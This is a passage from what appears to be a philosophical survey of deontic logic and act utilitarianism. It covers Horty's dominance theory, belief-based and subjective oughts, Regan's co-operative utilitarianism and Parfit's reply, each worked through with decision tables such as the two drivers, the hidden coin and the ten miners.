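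Trust also can't help when no action is dominated. Bentzen gives the example of two friends who can't communicate but would both like to meet in town. The value is 3 if both go, 2 if both stay at home and 1 if only one goes. It ought to be that each friend goes, because both go in the best history, but neither ought to see to it. Trust can also be misplaced. The victim who resists because he relies on the hero risks the worst outcome in the table, and Bentzen leaves whether such a risk is justified to the context.

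### Adding beliefs

The remaining option is to include the probabilities that Horty excluded. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use an example based on the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs surgery. The anesthetic is safe on an empty stomach and deadly otherwise. The patient ate an hour before being admitted, but because of a mistake in the chart, the anesthesiologist believes he didn't.

| | Empty stomach | Full stomach |
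|---|---|---|
| Give the anesthetic | 1 | −1 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 |

The patient has already eaten or not eaten, so these columns are two different moments that the anesthesiologist can't tell apart. Three theories give three verdicts:

- Horty's original theory looks only at the moment she is really in. Since the patient has eaten, she ought to withhold the anesthetic, though she has no way of knowing it.
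- A version based on knowledge compares her acts across both moments. Neither act dominates, so she has no obligation to give the anesthetic and none to withhold it.
- A version based on belief tells her to maximize expected value. If she is 90% confident that the stomach is empty, giving the anesthetic has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and she ought to give it.

The third verdict explains why we would excuse her when the patient dies. The second verdict has the same structure as McNamara's problem, because a small chance of disaster prevents an obligation that any sensible doctor would recognise.

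In the driving table, maximizing expected value requires McNamara to drive if the probability that someone runs a light in his path is below 1/11, or about 9%. Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, gives agents probabilities for each other's simultaneous choices and defines an attempt as a choice that maximizes the chance of success. That could close the second gap in the driving case, because McNamara can attempt to keep his appointment even though he can't guarantee it.

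Such a theory can fail to reach the same verdicts as dominance reasoning if its probabilities depend on the agent's own act. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe a variation with the following values.

| | Empty stomach | Full stomach |
|---|---|---|
| Give the anesthetic | 2 | 0 |
| Withhold it | 1 | 0 |

Giving the anesthetic dominates withholding it, yet on their definition she may have a belief-based obligation to withhold it. Suppose her probability for an empty stomach is 10% given that she gives the anesthetic and 90% given that she withholds it. The expected value is then 0.2 for giving it and 0.9 for withholding it. This case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and the obvious way to avoid it is to use the same probabilities for both acts whenever the act does not influence the state.

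A less drastic change would fit McNamara's complaint better, because he doesn't need an exact probability for what the other drivers will do. If every probability compatible with his evidence is below 1/11, driving has the higher expected value on all of them, so by maximality it is the only acceptable act and he ought to set off. The gambler, who knows nothing about her odds, would still have no obligation either way. This answers Horty's worry that probabilities are often unavailable, because a rough upper limit is much easier to establish than an exact probability. It doesn't answer the worry that probabilities of free choices are meaningless. Someone who holds that view can't appeal even to a rough limit, and needs another explanation of why people ought to keep appointments across town.

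## Judging an act before and after its outcome is known

Even if free choices have no probabilities, we can judge an act afterwards, when we know what everyone chose. According to orthodox act utilitarianism, an act is right if no alternative would have had better consequences, given what the other agents actually did.

Horty contrasts the orthodox and dominance theories using an example that he credits to Goldman's *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection* (1976) and that Lloyd Humberstone also discussed in 1983. Two drivers are heading towards each other on a one-lane road, with no time to stop or signal. Each must either swerve or continue, and they avoid a collision only if exactly one swerves. Avoiding a collision is worth 1, and colliding is worth 0.

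| | Other driver swerves | Other driver continues |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | 1 |
| Continue | 1 | 0 |

Neither continuing nor swerving dominates the other, so on the dominance theory both are right, even if the drivers crash. On the orthodox theory, which act is right depends on what the other driver does. If both continue and collide, continuing was wrong, because swerving would have prevented the crash. If the other driver swerved, continuing was right.

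Both verdicts are attractive. When the driver has to choose, nothing favours one act over the other, so it seems harsh to call either wrong. After the crash, he may well think he should have swerved.

The two theories can also disagree about a dominated act. Horty gives an example with the following values, and we add a story about a driver stuck behind a tractor on a blind bend.

| | Oncoming driver turns off | Oncoming driver stays on the road |
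|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the tractor | 1 | 1 |
| Overtake | 1 | 0 |

Overtaking is wrong on the dominance theory because waiting dominates it. But if the oncoming driver happens to turn off, overtaking is right on the orthodox theory, since waiting would have been no better. It is odd to call such a reckless act right because a stranger chose to turn off.

In a 1968 passage that Horty quotes, the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel defended relying on assumptions about what other agents do, arguing that without them we could not work out what act utilitarianism requires. The dominance theory shows that a utilitarian can do without such assumptions, although its verdict that both acts are right gives a driver little help in choosing between them.

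### One theory with two standpoints

Horty had previously developed the two theories separately. In 2011 he combined them into one, perspectival act utilitarianism, on which an act performed at one moment is right or wrong from the standpoint of a moment. That moment can be earlier, later, or the same. To judge an act performed at *m* from the standpoint of *m′*:

1. Take all the histories that pass through *m′*.
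2. Keep every state at *m* (every combination of choices by the other agents) that is compatible with at least one of those histories. Let *X* be the set of all histories in these states.
3. Compare the acts available at *m* by dominance, using only those states:

$$K \preceq_X K' \iff K \cap X \cap S \le K' \cap X \cap S \ \text{ for every state } S$$

The act is right from the standpoint of *m′* if no available act dominates it in this restricted comparison, and wrong otherwise.

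Suppose a driver continues and crashes. Judged from any moment up to and including his choice, the other driver might still swerve or continue, so both columns of the table remain, neither act dominates, and continuing is right. Judged from a moment after the crash, only the column in which the other driver continues remains. Swerving is worth 1 in that column and continuing is worth 0, so continuing was wrong. The dominance theory therefore gives the verdict from the earlier moments, and the orthodox theory gives the verdict from the later ones.

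The second step is important because it discards what the driver himself did. He continued in every history that passes through a moment after the crash. If we compared only the acts compatible with those histories, continuing would be the only one left, and it would be right by default. The theory avoids this by holding fixed what the other driver did but not the driver's own act.

In Goldman's own paper, rightness depends on time in a different way. A teacher promises her students that she will hand out a list of essay topics on Wednesday, but she puts off writing it and arrives without it. If "ought" implies "can", it is false on Wednesday that she ought to hand out the list. Goldman answers that the teacher was obligated as of Tuesday night, when she could still have written it. The verdict changes before the time of the act because the teacher loses an ability, whereas in Horty's theory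 it changes afterwards because other people's choices become settled.

Another of Goldman's cases shows a limit of Horty's theory. Jones can either attend a faculty meeting or talk to a student at the same hour. At the meeting she ought to vote for a motion, and with the student she ought to encourage the student to get psychiatric help. If we judge each future act only against the alternatives she would have at that moment, it seems that Jones ought now to plan on both voting and encouraging the student, which is impossible. Goldman points out that this inconsistency would not arise if we compared each act with everything else Jones could be doing at that hour. Horty also compares only the acts available at a single moment, but he avoids the contradiction because each verdict concerns a moment Jones may never reach. Judged beforehand, voting is right if she reaches the vote, and encouraging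 the student is right if she reaches that conversation. These verdicts don't determine whether she should go to the meeting or talk to the student.

### Does this remove the conflict?

Horty's theory removes the contradiction by allowing the same act to be right when judged from the moment of choice and wrong when judged later, from the hospital. But people who disagree about the crash may want to know whether the driver did anything blameworthy, and the theory doesn't determine which standpoint matters for that.

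The later verdict is not a better-informed answer to the question the driver faced. To see why, suppose he has a third option, pulling into a hedge, which would certainly avoid the other car but scratch the paint.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver continues |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | 1 |
| Continue | 1 | 0 |
| Pull into the hedge | 0.9 | 0.9 |

No act dominates another, so all three are right when the driver chooses. Afterwards, pulling into the hedge is wrong whatever the other driver did, because one of the other two acts would have been worth 1. Pulling into the hedge is surely still the sensible thing to do, and although the driver can work out beforehand that it will later count as wrong, that is no reason against it.

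According to objectivism, what someone ought to do depends on all the facts, including those nobody could know. *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* argues that a normative theory must sometimes be able to guide action correctly, and that this could never happen if objectivism were true. To be guided correctly, an agent has to reason from the theory to an act, and so must be able to form beliefs for the right reasons. The paper argues that objectivists about action must also be objectivists about belief, and that agents would then lack this ability. An objectivist could deny that link, since thinking that the best act depends on hidden facts does not obviously commit someone to the same view about what to believe.

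Goldman concedes that we rarely know enough to reach objective verdicts, but thinks we use them as an ideal from which we construct subjective verdicts, which depend on the agent's beliefs. That seems a better defence of the orthodox verdict than any claim that it guides choice. But the construction can't be simple, because in the hedge case the sensible act is one we know is not objectively best.

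So Horty's theory mostly describes the conflict. It uses only one definition and one variable, and it explains why people who seem to contradict each other may not be. We still need separate reasons for using the earlier standpoint when deciding or blaming, and the later one when thinking about what would have been better.

### Betting on a hidden coin

An earlier standpoint leaves open only what the other agents have not yet settled. It doesn't account for facts that are settled but unknown to the agent. This matters in three puzzles from Horty and the philosopher Eric Pacuit, in which a fair coin has already landed but is hidden from the gambler. The payoffs come from *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018).

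| | Act | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle 1 | Bet on heads | 10 | 0 |
| | Bet on tails | 0 | 10 |
| | Decline | 5 | 5 |
| Puzzle 2 | Bet on heads | 10 | 0 |
| | Decline | 10 | 10 |
| Puzzle 3 | Bet on heads | 10 | 0 |
| | Bet on tails | 0 | 10 |

As in the anesthesiologist's case, the columns are two moments that the agent can't tell apart, not states in Horty's sense. Nobody else is choosing, so the dominance theory compares her acts using only the column she is really in. Changing the standpoint makes no difference, because standpoints affect only which choices by other agents we consider. The results are strange:

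- **Puzzle 1.** If the coin shows heads, betting on heads is the only right act, and if it shows tails, betting on tails is. Either way she ought to gamble, and she knows this. Yet gambling could leave her with nothing when she could have had a certain 5.
- **Puzzle 2.** She should obviously decline, since that guarantees the most she could win. But if the coin shows heads, betting is just as good, so she has no obligation to decline. She therefore doesn't know that she ought to decline.
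- **Puzzle 3.** She ought to win, and knows it. But although one of her acts would in fact win, she can't knowingly choose it.

*Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit 2017) added action types to the logic. An action token is one performance by one agent at one moment. A type, such as betting on heads, is a pattern an agent can carry out at different moments with different results. One type is at least as good as another if carrying it out is at least as good at every moment the agent can't distinguish from the one she is in. Horty used this ordering in 2019 to define what he called epistemic oughts.

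This is dominance reasoning again, with the moments she can't tell apart as the columns of the decision table. In the first puzzle, no type dominates another, so she has no obligation to gamble. In the second, declining dominates betting, so she ought to decline. In the third, neither bet dominates and neither guarantees a win, so she has no obligation to win.

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca reach the same verdicts without types. In their models, the agent's knowledge distinguishes between histories as well as moments. When the gambler bets on heads, she can't tell whether the coin is showing heads or tails, but she can tell that she isn't betting on tails. Her uncertainty therefore links the two bets on heads without a label. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca keep Horty's original theory as an account of what an agent *objectively* ought to do and add a *subjective* ought based on the linked acts.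 So in the third puzzle, the gambler knows that she objectively ought to win, but it isn't true that she subjectively ought to.

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca object to two restrictions in the approach with types. First, it allows uncertainty only between whole moments, so with the ordinary knowledge operator an agent knows only what is already settled. The logic needs a second operator to express that she knows which bet she is placing. Second, moments she can't distinguish must offer the same types, but the language can't state this requirement because it doesn't mention types. They make a similar assumption about her options, but can write it as an axiom: if it is possible for her to know p, then she knows that p is possible.

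Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *Logics of Responsibility*, shows that the two approaches are closely related by proving that any model with types and finitely many acts, built to Horty's specifications, converts into one without types in which the corresponding claims about obligation are true. Elsewhere, the thesis uses a subjective ordering that also compares acts separately for each choice by other agents, but the proof requires a simpler version. Like Horty's ordering of types, the simpler version compares acts as whole sets, so it can miss cases like Ana's, where the express bus was better than the local one whatever Ben did.

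So the choice between the approaches is mainly a matter of logical convenience. Types match the way people describe their options, but the models without them have fewer parts and can handle other agents' choices more finely. No one has yet settled whether Horty's logic of epistemic oughts has a complete set of axioms, or whether the combined logic of objective and subjective oughts is complete for the models used in the examples. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca's completeness result for the combined logic covers more general models, in which the two oughts can use different values for the same history.

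### Ten miners and the need for beliefs

Ramírez Abarca applies the subjective ought to a thought experiment from an unpublished 1988 paper by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, rescuers don't know which, and water is rising. The rescuers can block one shaft, which saves all ten miners if they are in it and none if they are in the other. If the rescuers block neither shaft, nine miners survive.

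| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

It seems the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But it also seems they ought to block A if the miners are in A, and B if the miners are in B, so either way they ought to block one of the shafts. On Ramírez Abarca's account, this conclusion holds for the objective ought but not the subjective one.

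That removes the paradox but wouldn't satisfy the rescuers. Blocking neither shaft doesn't dominate blocking A or blocking B, so all three acts are subjectively right. The theory therefore still permits the rescuers to gamble with ten lives, though it no longer requires them to.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's later theory, which is based on beliefs and expected utility, does better here. If the rescuers think each shaft equally likely, blocking either one saves five miners on average, so they ought to block neither. They don't need an exact probability, because blocking neither has the highest expected value whenever the probability that the miners are in A is between 10% and 90%. Blocking neither is also the choice under maximin and minimax regret, which don't use probabilities.

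For the hidden coin, the belief-based verdicts depend on the gambler's confidence. In the first puzzle, all three acts have an expected value of 5 if she thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so she is not obliged to do any one of them. If she thinks heads is 60% likely, she ought to bet on heads. In the second puzzle, she ought to decline unless she is certain of heads. In the third puzzle, she may be obliged to bet on heads, but she is never obliged to win while she is uncertain, because no bet guarantees a win.

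Under both the subjective and the belief-based theories, an agent who ought to do something knows that she ought to, and can do it knowingly. This answers the complaint about guidance. The belief-based theory also lets us judge an act in hindsight. In the earlier hospital example, the anesthesiologist believed her patient's stomach was empty, but he had eaten, and he died. The theory describes both what she ought to have done given her beliefs and what she would have believed had she learned that he had eaten. The latter makes sense even if she had given that possibility a probability of zero, because the theory takes conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them by division. Together, these descriptions explain why we can excuse her while agreeing that she would have been right to act differently had she known.

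### When nothing settles what would have happened

The driver who crashed can say what would have happened if he had swerved, because the other driver's choice did not depend on his. An agent whose own act starts a chance process may be unable to say what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. Goldman avoids this problem by assuming that there is always a fully determinate fact about what would happen if someone acted otherwise. She notes that the philosopher David Lewis denied this, and that her principles would have to be more complicated without the assumption.

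Suppose a doctor can give a patient one of two drugs, each of which triggers an indeterministic process in the body. A cure is worth 1, no change 0, and a deterioration −1.

| | Possible outcomes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | Cure (90%), no change (10%) | 0.9 |
| Drug Y | Cure (60%), deterioration (40%) | 0.2 |

Suppose a doctor gives a patient treatment X instead of Y, and he doesn't improve. If Hájek is right about untossed coins, it is true neither that Y would have cured him nor that it would have made him worse. The orthodox theory requires comparing the actual outcome with the one Y would have produced, but then there is no such outcome to compare.

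Horty's formal definition still gives a verdict, but not a useful one, since it counts both drugs as right before and after the treatment, however it turns out. No other agent is involved, so the theory compares {1, 0} with {1, −1} as whole sets from every standpoint, and neither set is at least as good as the other. The definition therefore treats bad luck differently depending on its source. A gambler acted wrongly in retrospect if she lost because another person simultaneously chose the wrong hand, but not if she lost to a random process that her own bet set off.

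Hare distinguishes two objective senses of "ought". In one, you ought to do what an omniscient, rational creature with appropriate interests would want you to do. In the other, you ought to do what there is most reason to do. Hare argues that what you ought to do can differ between the two senses, even though an omniscient creature would know all the reasons.

The two drugs show one way this could happen. Suppose the omniscient creature knows how the treatment the doctor actually gives will turn out. There is no fact about how the other treatment would have turned out, so the creature uses its expected value. If she is going to give X and it will fail, the creature compares a certain 0 for X with an expected 0.2 for Y, and wants her to give Y. But there is most reason to give X, which is more likely to cure the patient and can't harm him. The creature's wishes also change with what she does.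 If she is going to give Y and it will make the patient worse, the creature compares a certain −1 for Y with an expected 0.9 for X, and wants her to give X. So whenever she is unlucky, she ought not, in this sense, to have given the drug she gave. This sense of "ought" is therefore a poor standard for criticizing her.

One could restore the missing side of the comparison by positing a hidden fact about what Y would have done. *No fact of the middle* (Khoo 2022) argues against such "middle facts", which are truths about what would have happened that no other facts entail. If they existed, we would not know them, and so we would not know whether regret is fitting in cases where we clearly do know. For example, a patient who refuses X and stays ill seems to have good reason for regret. If this depended on whether X would in fact have cured him, he could not tell whether to regret his refusal.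 A defender of middle facts could reply that he regrets giving up a 90% chance of a cure, which he knows he had, but then the middle fact does not help explain his regret.

Without such facts, the orthodox theory has three possible comparisons. The first is between the actual outcome and the other act's expected value, as the omniscient creature compares them. The second is between the expected values of the two acts. The third is between the actual outcome and every outcome the other act might have had. On this third test, an act is wrong only if all of those outcomes are at least as good as the actual one and some are better, and it is right if none of them is better.

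| What happens | Actual outcome against expected value | Expected value against expected value | Actual outcome against every possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X cures | Right | Right | Right |
| X changes nothing | Wrong | Right | No verdict |
| Y cures | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Y makes him worse | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Comparing expected values seems best for judging the doctor's decision, and it is essentially Hájek's repair of consequentialism. But it gives the same verdict before and after the treatment, so using it means giving up the idea that an outcome can show an act to have been wrong. The last comparison keeps that idea and needs no hidden facts. When X changes nothing, this comparison gives no verdict, because Y might have cured the patient or made him worse. The doctor can regret that the patient is still ill, but has no basis for saying that the other drug would have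 been better.

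## When several agents choose at once

A doctor can assume that a patient's body doesn't reason about her, but other people do. When they are also trying to do what is right, what each person ought to do can depend on what the others do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described a case of this kind in 1965, and Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) gave it the form most later writers use. In Regan's version, Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence whether the other pushes. Each number is the overall value of an outcome.

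| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Pushing is better for Whiff if Poof pushes, and not pushing is better if Poof does not, so neither act dominates the other. The same is true for Poof. Dominance act utilitarianism therefore permits all four combinations, including the two that achieve nothing.

The orthodox theory, act utilitarianism, excludes the two cases in which only one agent pushes, because either agent could have done better by acting differently. But it allows both the case in which they both push and the case in which neither does. If neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did, since pushing alone would have reduced the value from 6 to 0. Both therefore acted rightly according to the theory, though together they could have achieved 10. Whiff and Poof have done exactly what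 act utilitarianism requires, so this objection differs from the familiar complaint that the theory is hard to apply.

### Attempts to make pushing the only right act

If Whiff assigns probability *p* to Poof pushing, then pushing has an expected value of 10*p* and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − *p*). Pushing has the higher expected value when *p* is above 0.375, and that is when he ought to push according to Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's belief-based theory. If he has no idea what Poof will do, he may be inclined to set *p* at one half, which gives 5 for pushing and 3 for not pushing.

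This argument has a flaw that Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, traces to work in game theory. If the reasoning is sound, Poof will follow it too and will certainly push, so the probability of one half was wrong. The mistake is harmless here, because certainty that Poof will push only strengthens the case for pushing, but it matters with other numbers. In one of Regan's variations, the outcome is worth 5 instead of 0 if Whiff pushes alone. If each thinks the other is equally likely to push or not, Whiff gets 7.5 on average from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so he pushes. Poof gets 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so he doesn't. They end up with 5, which is less than if both had pushed or neither had.

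Assigning equal chances leads to even worse results in large groups. Suppose ten people must all join a political campaign for it to succeed. Success is worth 100, and each person could instead do 6 units of good by giving to charity. If each of the other nine has a 50% chance of joining, the chance that they all join is 1 in 512, so joining has an expected value of about 0.2. All ten therefore give to charity and achieve 60 instead of 100. Joining is the better choice only if each of the others is more than 73% likely to join, assuming their choices are independent. Hayward's main example, the Altruist's Dilemma, has this structure. Henry, a young altruist, learns that political reform would do the most good but is unlikely to succeed, so he should earn money and donate it. Then he realizes that reform is unlikely largely because people like him keep reaching that conclusion.

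Another argument is that Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so the theory must require the same act of both, and pushing is the better act for both to perform. Regan answers with a case in which the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Their positions are still identical, but they satisfy act utilitarianism only if they act differently. If they must follow the same strategy, the best they can do is each push with probability 0.8, which gives an average of 3.2.

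Whiff might also reason that Poof, as an act utilitarian, will push if Whiff pushes and refrain if Whiff refrains. This assumes that Poof *would* satisfy act utilitarianism whatever Whiff did, but we know only that he does satisfy it. If each agent would satisfy the theory whatever the other did, each one's choice would determine the other's, and the description of the case rules out such influence.

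Even an agreement to push may not help. If Poof keeps it, Whiff should keep it, and if Poof breaks it, Whiff should break it too, so both satisfy act utilitarianism if both break it. Regan accepts that most people who make an agreement expect the other side to keep it, and that act utilitarians could use agreements. But he argues that agreements rely on a general practice of keeping them, which act utilitarianism doesn't guarantee will exist.

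Regan discusses a different proposal, in connection with the philosopher Peter Singer, which gives each participant credit for an equal share of a joint benefit. Suppose 60 people out of 100 must take part to produce a benefit worth 50, and each could instead do 1 unit of good alone. If 59 are already taking part, Jones would get credit for 50/60 by joining, which is less than 1. Under this proposal he should therefore stay out, and the whole benefit is lost. Counting the difference his act makes is clearly better, since by joining he gains 50 and loses only 1.

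### Right acts by members and by groups

Horty extends his theory to groups by treating each combination of the members' acts as a single act of the group. The states are the possible choices of everyone outside the group. In the button case, nobody is outside the pair, so the pair acts rightly only if both push. We can then ask whether a group acts rightly if all its members do, and whether all the members act rightly if the group does.

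| | Judged at or before the choice (dominance theory) | Judged afterwards (orthodox theory) |
|---|---|---|
| If every member acts rightly, does the group? | No. One may push while the other does not, achieving 0. | No. Neither may push, achieving 6. |
| If the group acts rightly, does every member? | No. A best combination can include a dominated act. | Yes. |

The answer to the first question is no under both theories, but the dominance theory permits a worse failure, in which only one agent pushes and each agent could have improved the outcome by acting differently. Under the orthodox theory, the agents' acts are always in equilibrium, meaning that no agent could have improved the outcome alone, although there may be a better equilibrium.

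The orthodox answer to the second question is easy to prove. If a member could have improved the outcome by acting differently, the group could have too, so its act was not the best available. Under the dominance theory, Horty gives a counterexample with the same values as the earlier case of the driver stuck behind a tractor. If one driver overtakes while the other turns off, the pair achieves 1, the highest possible value, and so acts rightly. But the driver who overtakes acts wrongly, because waiting dominates overtaking.

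The conflict is less serious when each combination of acts has a single value and there are finitely many acts, because a group can then always achieve its best outcome without anyone choosing a dominated act. If waiting dominates overtaking, waiting is at least as good whatever the other driver does, so replacing overtaking with waiting in a best combination produces another best combination. The more serious problem is that avoiding dominated acts doesn't guarantee the best outcome. Whiff and Poof can both avoid them and still end up with 0.

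### Why a theory about individual acts is not enough

Regan wanted a utilitarian theory that works for individuals and groups alike. He defines three guarantees such a theory might offer, which we can call:

- **Individual success.** Anyone who satisfies the theory produces the best outcome she can, given what everyone else does.
- **Universal success.** If everyone satisfies the theory, they together produce the best outcome they can.
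- **Adaptability.** However many people satisfy the theory, they together produce the best outcome they can, given what the others do.

Orthodox act utilitarianism guarantees individual success but not universal success. A rule requiring everyone to do their part in the best group pattern of action guarantees universal success, but it can make an individual fail, since it requires Whiff to push even when Poof will not. Dominance act utilitarianism guarantees neither, because it permits Whiff to push alone.

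Adaptability entails the other two guarantees, individual and universal success. Regan proves that no theory directed only at individual acts can guarantee both, so none can be adaptable. Roughly, such a theory selects some of the acts open to an agent, given what others do, and the agent satisfies it just by performing one of those acts. Suppose such a theory did guarantee both kinds of success.

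1. If Poof does not push, Whiff produces the best outcome he can only by not pushing. Individual success means that the theory can't select pushing. It must select something, so it selects not pushing, and Whiff satisfies it by not pushing.
2. By the same reasoning, if Whiff does not push, Poof satisfies the theory by not pushing.
3. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory. They achieve 6 when they could have achieved 10, which contradicts universal success.

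Requiring agents to use a perfect method for working out which act the theory selects doesn't help. Whiff and Poof might both use it and each correctly find that he should not push, given that the other won't.

A theory could get around the proof by requiring that, if the other agent does not push, you also refrain and move your finger further from your button than he moves his. Two agents can't both do that, so they can't both satisfy the theory by not pushing. Regan excludes such theories by considering only the choice between pushing and not pushing. Sobel (1985), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, objects that Regan never precisely defines the class of theories he rules out, so it is unclear whether it includes every earlier form of utilitarianism. R. M. Hare's two-level theory, for example, may fall outside the class. But Sobel adds that Hare's theory offers neither guarantee, so falling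 outside the class doesn't help it.

### Co-operative utilitarianism

Since no requirement on acts alone is enough, Regan's own theory also makes demands on how agents think. According to co-operative utilitarianism, each agent ought to co-operate with whoever else is co-operating to produce the best outcome possible, given what everyone else does. In outline, the agent must:

1. Be ready to do her part in the best plan for the group of co-operators, whoever they turn out to be.
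2. Identify the others who are willing, who understand the situation, and who correctly identify their fellow co-operators.
3. Find out what the non-co-operators are doing, or how they would respond to what the co-operators do.
4. Work out the best plan for the co-operators, given that behaviour.
5. Do her part in it.

If Whiff and Poof both do this, they recognise each other as co-operators and push. If Poof selfishly refuses to push, Whiff finds that he has nobody to co-operate with, and the best plan for Whiff alone is not to push. They achieve only 6, but only Poof has failed to satisfy the theory. The proof doesn't apply to the theory because satisfying it depends on the agents' willingness and beliefs as well as their acts, so when neither pushes, their acts alone don't show whether they satisfied it.

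For the same reason, a good outcome isn't enough to satisfy the theory. Suppose Poof is selfish and pushes only because he wrongly thinks it will benefit him. Whiff, who realizes this, should push too, and if Whiff does, they achieve 10. But Poof has not done what the theory requires, because he has not co-operated.

The difference from act utilitarianism is clearer with more people. Regan discusses a society of 1,000 people under a dictator. An uprising of at least 500 would succeed, a smaller one would end in executions, and the secret police would catch anyone who tried to organise one. If everybody stays at home, everybody satisfies act utilitarianism, because no one could have started a successful uprising alone. Under Regan's theory, if 600 people are willing to rise and correctly identify each other, they ought to rise, but if only 300 are willing, they ought to stay at home.

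### Identifying the co-operators

The second step looks circular. Whether Poof is a co-operator depends partly on whether he correctly identifies Whiff as one, which depends on whether Whiff correctly identifies Poof. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison had dismissed the economist Roy Harrod's earlier version of the idea as either circular or self-contradictory. Whiff and Poof might both be willing to co-operate, but each might count the other as a non-co-operator. If those judgments counted as correct under the theory, both could satisfy it without pushing, and it would no longer be adaptable.

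Co-operation might also require infinitely many beliefs. Whiff must believe that Poof is willing, that Poof believes Whiff is willing, that Poof believes Whiff believes Poof is willing, and so on. Regan replies that people can co-operate without considering all these levels. They need true beliefs at the lowest few and no false beliefs at the higher ones. To answer the charge of circularity, he constructs a detailed procedure with finitely many steps, designed so that those who successfully complete it identify all the others who do, and no one else.

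Even if the procedure is logically sound, it is difficult for people to follow. Two friends who know each other well could do so, but the dictator's 600 opponents would have great difficulty identifying each other without attracting the police. If they make mistakes and stay at home, the theory implies that they failed to do what they ought, but it offers little guidance on how to do better.

Regan himself also raises the worry that Whiff seems to need to know that someone will perform the right act at the end before he can count her as a co-operator. But if he knew how everyone would act, he could simply apply act utilitarianism. Regan answers that Whiff needs to know only that she will follow the best plan as she sees it, and can then work out what that plan is.

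Sobel doubts that the theory recommends different acts from act utilitarianism. Once we hold fixed what everybody else does, it seems to allow Whiff exactly the same acts. The two theories differ only over which *combinations* of acts can result when everyone satisfies them. This seems right, and it limits what the theory can offer someone deciding whether to push. Regan would not be too troubled, since he says his main concern is theory and that the competing forms of utilitarianism tend to agree in practice.

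### Several equally good plans

Telling co-operators to do their part in *the* best plan assumes there is only one. Suppose 60 out of 100 people must take part to produce a benefit worth 110, and anyone who stays out does 1 unit of good alone. The best plans have exactly 60 participants and achieve 150, but there are more than 10<sup>28</sup> ways to choose the 60. If all 100 are willing and each independently takes part with probability 0.6, fewer than 60 will turn up about 46% of the time, and the average result is about 100, no better than if nobody had taken part. Raising the probability to 0.7 brings the average to about 139, still short of 150.

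*What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), the unpublished draft that contains the example of the ten miners, describes simpler ties. Two people must choose the same act from a pair, and it doesn't matter which. If the choice is whether to push a button, they can only hope to be lucky. If the choice is between calling "heads" and "tails", most people would call "heads" and expect the other person to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option salient.

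Salience can even favour a plan that is not among the best. In Parfit's example, two rescuers can save people only if both choose the same one of three acts. They save nine people if both choose the first act, and ten if both choose the second or both choose the third. The first act is salient because it is the only one that saves nine. If both choose it, they save nine for certain, but if each picks at random between the other two, they save five on average. Under a theory that requires each rescuer to do his part in a best plan, they would have to pick between those two, even though the first act is the sensible choice.

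### Parfit's reply

Parfit thinks that Regan's project is misguided and that act consequentialism needs at most a small addition. The usual theory judges each act separately, treating what others do as part of the circumstances. Parfit adds that we can also judge a group's acts together, without treating its members' behaviour as fixed. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each acts rightly but they *together* act wrongly. These verdicts are consistent, just as people who are each weak can be strong together. Horty's group theory gives the same verdict if we judge the acts afterwards.

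This addition doesn't guide either agent's choice. Parfit replies that it doesn't need to, because it concerns objective rightness, whereas agents should be guided by subjective rightness. He thinks the practical problem is easy for Whiff and Poof. The best outcome is unique and therefore salient, so each should expect the other to aim for it, and should push. This prediction isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on the theory already requiring them to push. Two egoists who both wanted the best outcome could make the same prediction.

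Parfit's reply works well for two people and two buttons, where the prediction only has to raise the probability that the other person will push above 0.375. He admits that it doesn't guarantee the best joint result. If a credible joker has told each agent that the other will not push, neither should push, and Parfit blames the joker instead of the theory. Regan's proof still holds, so the remaining disagreement is about whether a utilitarian theory should provide this guarantee. Parfit's case against requiring it is strong because Regan's procedure would be so difficult to follow.

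Hayward denies that salience can solve the Altruist's Dilemma. He thinks salience can settle a choice only when the reasons on each side are equally strong, and Henry has a stronger act-utilitarian reason to give to charity unless he can expect enough others to join him. To change that in the campaign that needs ten people, a salient plan would have to make each of the other nine more than 73% likely to join.

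### Blaming people for being uncooperative

Some philosophers want to find fault with at least one individual whenever a group acts wrongly. An undated manuscript, *Evaluating the Uncooperativeness Solution to the Mismatch Problem*, considers two voters who both vote for the worse of two candidates. Each would have voted that way whatever the other did, and a split vote would have had the worst outcome. Michael Zimmerman holds that each voter ought to do the best he can while not being intransigent in this way. Brian Kierland, Frank Jackson and Felix Pinkert instead criticise the voters' characters, and on their view the acts themselves are permissible.

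In the manuscript's counterexample, two faulty voting machines accept only matching votes. Both voters choose the worse candidate, and neither can vote differently given what the other is going to do. Yet each would have voted for the better candidate if the other had, so neither is uncooperative.

The example doesn't fit Horty's framework, in which every combination of different agents' choices must be possible. Someone might reasonably deny that the voters make separate choices. Under Regan's theory, the voters would still be at fault if the machines left them free to co-operate, because two voters who followed his procedure would have elected the better candidate.

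### How far trust can help

Bentzen's account of trust generalises Horty's account of what an individual ought to do by assigning a level to each round of deleting dominated acts. At level 1, agents trust only themselves and have exactly the obligations in Horty's theory. The victim in the earlier hold-up example is first obliged to resist at level 2.

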